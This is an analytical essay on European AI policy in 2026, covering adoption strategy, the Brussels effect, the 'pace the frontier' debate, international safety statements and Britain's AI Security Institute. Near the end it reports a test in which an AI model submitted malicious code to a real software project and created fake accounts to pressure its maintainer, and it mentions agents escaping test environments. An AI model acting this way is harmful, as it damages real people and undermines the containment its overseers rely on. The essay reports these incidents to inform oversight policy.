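The main difficulty for a European laboratory that found a better method would be keeping its advantage. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. If the European laboratory published its method, American companies could test it within weeks on many times as many chips. Keeping the method secret would delay them but make it harder to recruit academics. The leading AI companies also increasingly use AI in their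 own research, so they may find the better method first.

Most of these projects would fail, and public funders find it hard to stop funding a failing project with partners in several countries. Spending modest amounts on a range of projects is still sensible because one success could be worth far more than the total cost, but Europe cannot rely on this approach to secure good models by a particular date.

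### Adoption without leading models

The cheapest strategy is to let others build the best models and focus on using them well. Martens argued in 2024 that Europe could raise productivity "below" the frontier by building specialised products on existing models, at a small fraction of the computing cost of building frontier models. Developers were already making many such products, so he saw no reason to subsidise them. He wanted clearer rules, deeper venture capital markets and easier cooperation between European start-ups and American technology companies.

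His cost forecasts have a mixed record. He expected the infrastructure for a frontier model to cost as much as $500 billion by 2030, which Europe could not afford and even the largest American companies would find difficult. Epoch AI estimates worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, which suggests that he underestimated how much the industry could raise. That mistake strengthens his case against Europe trying to match the industry's spending.

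Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom Commission President von der Leyen appointed in June as her special envoy for industrial AI, made a similar case to commissioners in September. He told them to use AI for productivity instead of chasing American and Chinese models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI*.

He planned a full report for March 2027 but delivered a blueprint on 30 November because AI was advancing so fast. He describes Europe as "far behind" in developing AI and gives it 12 to 18 months to build momentum in industrial AI, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He selects six sectors where Europe is already strong: health, transport, advanced manufacturing, farming and food, defence and space, and robotics. Each of his ten initiatives has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months,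 according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). He wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing.

The blueprint is not purely about adoption. Snabe also recommends a European chip design house and European models for industry, research and cybersecurity. His most ambitious target is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. If world capacity kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year for another four years, Europe's would have to grow by a factor of:

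3.3 × 3^(1/4) ≈ 4.3 a year

The gigafactories would provide a one-time increase that more than doubles the EU's public AI computing power. Nearly all of the growth in the EU's AI computing power would have to come from private companies, quite possibly American ones building in Europe.

The recommendations are not binding. The Commission is reviewing them and accepting comments until 22 January 2027, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Snabe's background drew criticism. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reported that he was chair of Siemens, which had recently helped to weaken the AI Act. Siemens sells industrial software and would gain from simpler rules and public support for AI in factories. His advice may still be right, but someone without such an interest should check which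 rules he proposes to simplify.

The best argument for this strategy is that most of the economic gain from AI may come from using it. The European Commission reported in October 2025 that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. American businesses use it about as much, so a European company that moved quickly could get ahead of its competitors. But the Commission has so far earmarked only €1 billion for funding calls to spread AI through industry and the public sector, a tenth of the public money planned for gigafactories.

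The strategy's weakness is that it leaves European firms dependent on their model suppliers, and Martens was writing before the American cut-off of June 2026. Even without another cut-off, a supplier could raise its prices or start selling the same industrial product itself. European firms can partly protect themselves by designing products that work with several models.

If AI is a normal technology, adoption offers the most for its cost of the three strategies. If superintelligence arrives soon, adoption helps Europe least, because a country that uses AI well would still have no say in how its supplier built it. A modest European fallback model would reduce that risk somewhat and give some of the gigafactories' chips an obvious use.

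### What leaders settled in Dublin

EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about AI's dangers, were due to brief them. The meeting was informal, so it produced no binding decisions. Leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). European Council President António Costa wanted faster adoption and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

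The leaders postponed the decision on funding. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider technological sovereignty, nearly 17 times the sum expected for the gigafactories, and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting. In late November the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to invest in critical technologies, as part of a draft law on quantum computing. Costa expects a larger contribution from the European Competitiveness Fund, but that fund is part of the disputed 2028–2034 budget, which any one of the 27 governments can veto.

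Leaders also discussed safety but did not agree on new rules. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027, when bidding for the four smaller gigafactories also closes.

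## European influence on rules and diplomacy abroad

A government without a leading laboratory can still influence frontier AI if foreign companies follow its rules worldwide or other governments copy them. It can also bring governments and companies together and persuade them to act, and the EU has tried both approaches.

The United States and China also compete for influence over AI rules, and they have an advantage over Europe. Clingendael (2026), a Dutch think tank, notes that both countries embed their ideas about governance in the technology they sell. China, for example, requires generated content to reflect socialist values, so a country that adopts a Chinese model may import some of China's political preferences. Europe exports few models, so it has to rely mostly on its laws and diplomats.

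### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how EU rules spread beyond Europe without a treaty. She developed the idea in her 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. Companies that must follow an EU rule in Europe sometimes find it simpler to follow it everywhere. Microsoft did this in 2018, when it gave customers worldwide the main rights in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Other governments also sometimes pass similar laws, often because their exporters already comply and want domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

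Bradford gives five conditions under which companies apply European rules worldwide. Frontier AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The EU market is too large to give up | Mostly, since Europeans use AI about as much as Americans do |
| The EU has the expertise and power to enforce its rules | Partly, since the AI Office has strong powers but few staff |
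| The EU wants stricter rules than others | Yes for frontier models, less clearly for other AI since the Digital Omnibus |
| The regulated activity cannot move elsewhere to escape the rules | Yes for sales to Europeans, no for training and internal use |
| A separate version for Europe is not worth the trouble | Yes for training and testing, no for features, filters and launch dates |

The last two conditions matter most here. A developer can't avoid the AI Act by moving its headquarters to Texas, but it can keep a system for internal use.

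Whether a separate European version is worth making depends on the rule. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and would gain nothing by testing the same weights separately for each continent. A European rule on testing before release therefore benefits users in Brazil and India too. Content filters and launch dates are different because a company can easily set them country by country.

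In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI Act would spread abroad, both through companies applying them worldwide and through other governments copying them. They thought large American technology companies would be especially likely to apply the Act's rules on high-risk systems worldwide. They wrote before ChatGPT's release and before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, so their prediction mostly concerned rules that the EU has since postponed until December 2027.

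### What companies do outside Europe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the best evidence that the Code of Practice affects companies' conduct outside Europe. It covers both the Code and California's law in a single document, and OpenAI did not write a looser policy for everyone outside Europe.

But OpenAI already had a safety policy, and California would have required a framework anyway, so the document does not show how much difference the Code made. Requirements that appear in the Code but not in American law are a better test. For example, the Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI has published none. Several signatories have also weakened their public pledges to pause, despite the Code's rule on holding back unsafe models. They may have made stricter promises in confidential documents, but nobody outside the AI Office can check.

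The Code's reporting rules also benefit Europe more than anyone else. The AI Office receives an unredacted report on each model, while a Brazilian regulator must rely on what the company publishes. The Code may lead to better tests worldwide, but it gives other governments no power to examine the results.

Developers do not always present European law as a model, even when they want similar rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and an exemption from American antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this had become law in Europe in August 2025 and that Amodei did not mention it.

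Companies have also withheld products from Europe or delayed them there. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the US and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority raised questions. In 2024 Meta held back models that could process images, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the EU competition rules that apply to large platforms. Tencent's licence for several models excludes the EU.

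These cases are evidence against the Brussels effect, because the companies found it easier to treat Europe separately than to change their products everywhere. But they provide little evidence about the AI Act's rules on frontier models, because most of the disputes concerned data protection or competition, and most began before those rules applied. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available to Europeans from its launch in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began. Europeans waited longest in 2026 for the Mythos models, because of Anthropic's partner programme and the American order.

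### Which governments copied what

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the foreign law that most clearly resembles the EU's. It places extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and lending, and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. The EU's rules for such uses will take effect almost two years after South Korea's.

South Korea copied only part of the EU's rules. Its law bans no uses of AI, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Its safety duties for the most powerful systems start at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times the EU threshold and the same figure that President Biden's executive order used in October 2023. EU negotiators agreed on their own threshold a few weeks after that order, so the United States probably influenced the EU's use of compute to identify frontier models.

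California matters more, because most of the leading developers are based there. SB 53 and the Code both require safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risk, but there is little evidence that California copied Europe. Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025, a day before the EU published the final Code, and credited the recommendations of a working group that Governor Newsom had appointed. Drafts of the Code had been public for months, however. The bill and the Code also both drew on safety policies that companies had already written and on promises they had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. California's legislators certainly knew about the European rules, but they chose the American compute threshold and much weaker enforcement, and New York then copied California.

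Europe's influence on AI law elsewhere has been mixed. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, as the AI Act does, and Vietnam passed a similar law a year later. Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The American government opposes the European approach outright.

The EU's product rules have therefore spread mostly to countries without a leading AI laboratory. They may protect job applicants in Seoul or São Paulo, but they do little to reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI, because the companies that train the models are usually in California. A US federal law would do more for frontier safety than copies of the AI Act in a dozen other countries.

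### Von der Leyen's change of position

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has talked about very advanced AI for longer than most European leaders. In May 2025 she said that AI would approach human reasoning "already next year", and scientists asked her in an open letter to withdraw the remark. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had asked the Commission for its evidence and reported that this included statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The forecast looks much less rash now because AI has advanced so quickly since then, but the Commission had still relied on people with an interest in making it.

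In her State of the Union address that September, von der Leyen called European AI essential to Europe's independence. But five days after the American cut-off order of June 2026, she told G7 leaders and technology executives that the US and the EU had to be "strong partners in AI". She said it was in both sides' interest that their citizens and companies could use the best models safely, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. On 27 August she told French business leaders that AI was "an economic and technological battle", but mainly advised them to use it more, The National (2026) reported.

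She went further in her next State of the Union address, on 16 September 2026:

> "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology"

Von der Leyen argued that Europe could draw the most value from AI even if others developed it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from the previous year. She still wanted European independence but had changed how she wanted to achieve it. In the official text of her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), she insists that Europe's fate "must remain in the hands of Europeans". She also defended the gigafactories.

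In the same speech, she gave her strongest warning about AI so far. She described models that could enable hacking on an unprecedented scale, agents that had escaped their test environments, and the growing danger of models that improve themselves. She backed "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the development or release of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the Commission's pledges to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts, and to work with like-minded partners on testing models, verification and early warning. She named Canada and the United Kingdom among those partners.

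Her position differed sharply from that of President Trump, who had shown little interest in the executives' warnings, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026).

### Whether Europe can slow what it does not build

The phrase "pace the frontier" came from Amodei's essay of 12 September, four days before the speech. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei urged rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

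Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Von der Leyen invited this criticism by relying on the companies' authority. She said that if their chief executives thought it was time to slow down, Europe should be clear about it too. This is a weak reason for a regulator to act, because the executives could change their minds and a slowdown could suit companies that are already ahead.

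A warning can still be right if a company gave it first. An executive who says the industry is moving too fast is arguing partly against their own commercial interest, which makes the warning more credible than a boast about a future model. But the Commission had better evidence than executives' warnings, and could have cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents instead.

The other main objection is that Europe cannot slow the development of AI systems it does not build. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported a mixed response from members of the European Parliament, with sceptics noting that most leading developers are based elsewhere. The objection is largely right about training, since the AI Act does not give European officials the power to halt a training run in California.

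Competition law gives the EU one power over the pace of AI development that does not depend on having its own laboratory. It forbids agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", so an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly could be an illegal cartel. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The exemption Amodei wants from the US government would not protect Anthropic from a similar EU case.

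EU competition law allows agreements between competitors if they bring benefits that consumers share, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition. AI laboratories could argue that agreeing to a short, verified pause for safety work meets these conditions, and the Commission can give companies informal guidance on new questions. In return, it could require, for example, that outsiders check the pause and that smaller developers such as Mistral remain free to catch up. The Commission's list of pledges does not mention competition law, although its help would be most useful there.

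Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the laboratories and did not name the companies she would invite. By early December, nothing public indicated that it had taken place. The Commission was by then considering investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to be invited. Both would have good reason to be guarded in a friendly discussion with the Commission, since it might fine them heavily.

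Anthropic began to slow down without European help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait addresses internal use, the part of frontier development that is hardest for European law to reach.

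The training delay may have very little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and one company's pause does not stop its competitors. A slowdown long enough to matter would need several companies to agree to it and a way to check that they complied, and governments could help with both.

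Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for when nobody can show that a system remains under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with industry to deregulate. His criticism applies more to the high-risk rules than to the frontier ones. Uuk's is more serious because it concerns the subject of the speech. Von der Leyen supported a slower pace without saying how slow it should be or what should happen if a company refused.

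### The 21 countries and the Paris Call

European governments also tried to build support for common rules. According to Brookings (2026), G7 leaders had already met with AI executives in France that summer, and in July the UN had held the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states.

The Dutch government published an international AI strategy (2026) in July. On 22 September it released a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the statement's three main demands. It calls for companies to be required to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them, and for governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider creating an international body that could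 set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reaches agreed thresholds.

France did not sign that statement, but on 9 November it joined five other countries and ten companies in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The details below come from The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

| | Statement of 22 September | Paris Call of 9 November |
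|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 21 countries and the European Commission | Six countries and ten companies |
| Examples | Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, Canada, Australia, Singapore | France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Notable absentees | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | US, China, Google, Meta |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with outside experts | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
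| Incidents | Governments share reports | Signatories share alerts |
| Thresholds | A new body could convene states at agreed capability levels | No common risk limits or deadlines |
| Legally binding? | No | No |

The statement's demands go further than the Paris Call's, but no one who builds a leading model or governs a country where most of them are built has signed it. Much of it would extend to others the rules that its EU signatories already have in Article 55 and the Code. It goes beyond European law mainly in proposing an international body. If that body could verify compliance in every country, it would cover models that the AI Act misses.

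Leading developers signed the Paris Call but gave up very little by doing so. It commits OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to less than the Code, which all three had already signed. The Call could still be useful in signatory countries that have no comparable rules.

The split between the two texts weakened Europe's position. Germany's chancellor and the Commission president signed one, and France's president promoted the other seven weeks later. A company that dislikes mandatory testing can cite the Paris Call as evidence that it supports international cooperation. Canada signed both texts and would be a natural country to try to combine them.

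The larger obstacle is the absence of the United States and China, because a global pause or an inspection system would achieve little without them. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). That is close to what the 21 countries wanted, but the UN can't create it over American or Chinese objections. Europe can keep the proposal ready in case one of them changes its mind, which a serious accident might cause.

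### Britain's access without a law

Britain has not signed the September statement or any treaty on frontier AI, and it has no law requiring developers to submit their models for testing. Its AI Security Institute has still examined several leading models before release, including Fable 5.

The British government founded the institute in 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute hired researchers from leading laboratories and published Inspect, free software that other organisations now use to test models. In spring 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had not yet given the institute access to their models before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had together tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

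Companies gave the institute access in large part because its staff are skilled. The staff can find flaws that a company missed and can consult British intelligence agencies about cyberattacks and weapons, and the company gets this expert testing for free.

In October 2026 the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which shows what such access can reveal. During a test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often. The AI Office has published nothing comparable from its own tests. The incident is also a warning to the office that it needs to contain any dangerous model it runs, since the British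 test had left internet access switched on.

The institute still depends on companies' consent and cannot delay a release, whatever it finds. But its lack of power may be one reason companies let it see so much. A laboratory risks little by showing an unfinished model to researchers who cannot fine it, whereas anything it tells the AI Office could be used in a case against it. If so, the EU could not match the British institute's access just by hiring better engineers, although it needs them anyway. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical expertise to keep its advantages in applied AI, even if it doesn't try to win the race to build the largest models. That expertise would also help it judge developers' safety claims.

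Von der Leyen's promise to work with Britain on testing models suggests a way to combine British skill with European legal powers. Under Article 92 the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the British institute has more relevant experience than almost anyone else. But Britain would have reason to hesitate, because developers might stop showing the institute their unreleased models if they learned that its findings could lead to European fines. Sharing test methods and training European staff would be safer for the institute than sharing its findings about particular companies.
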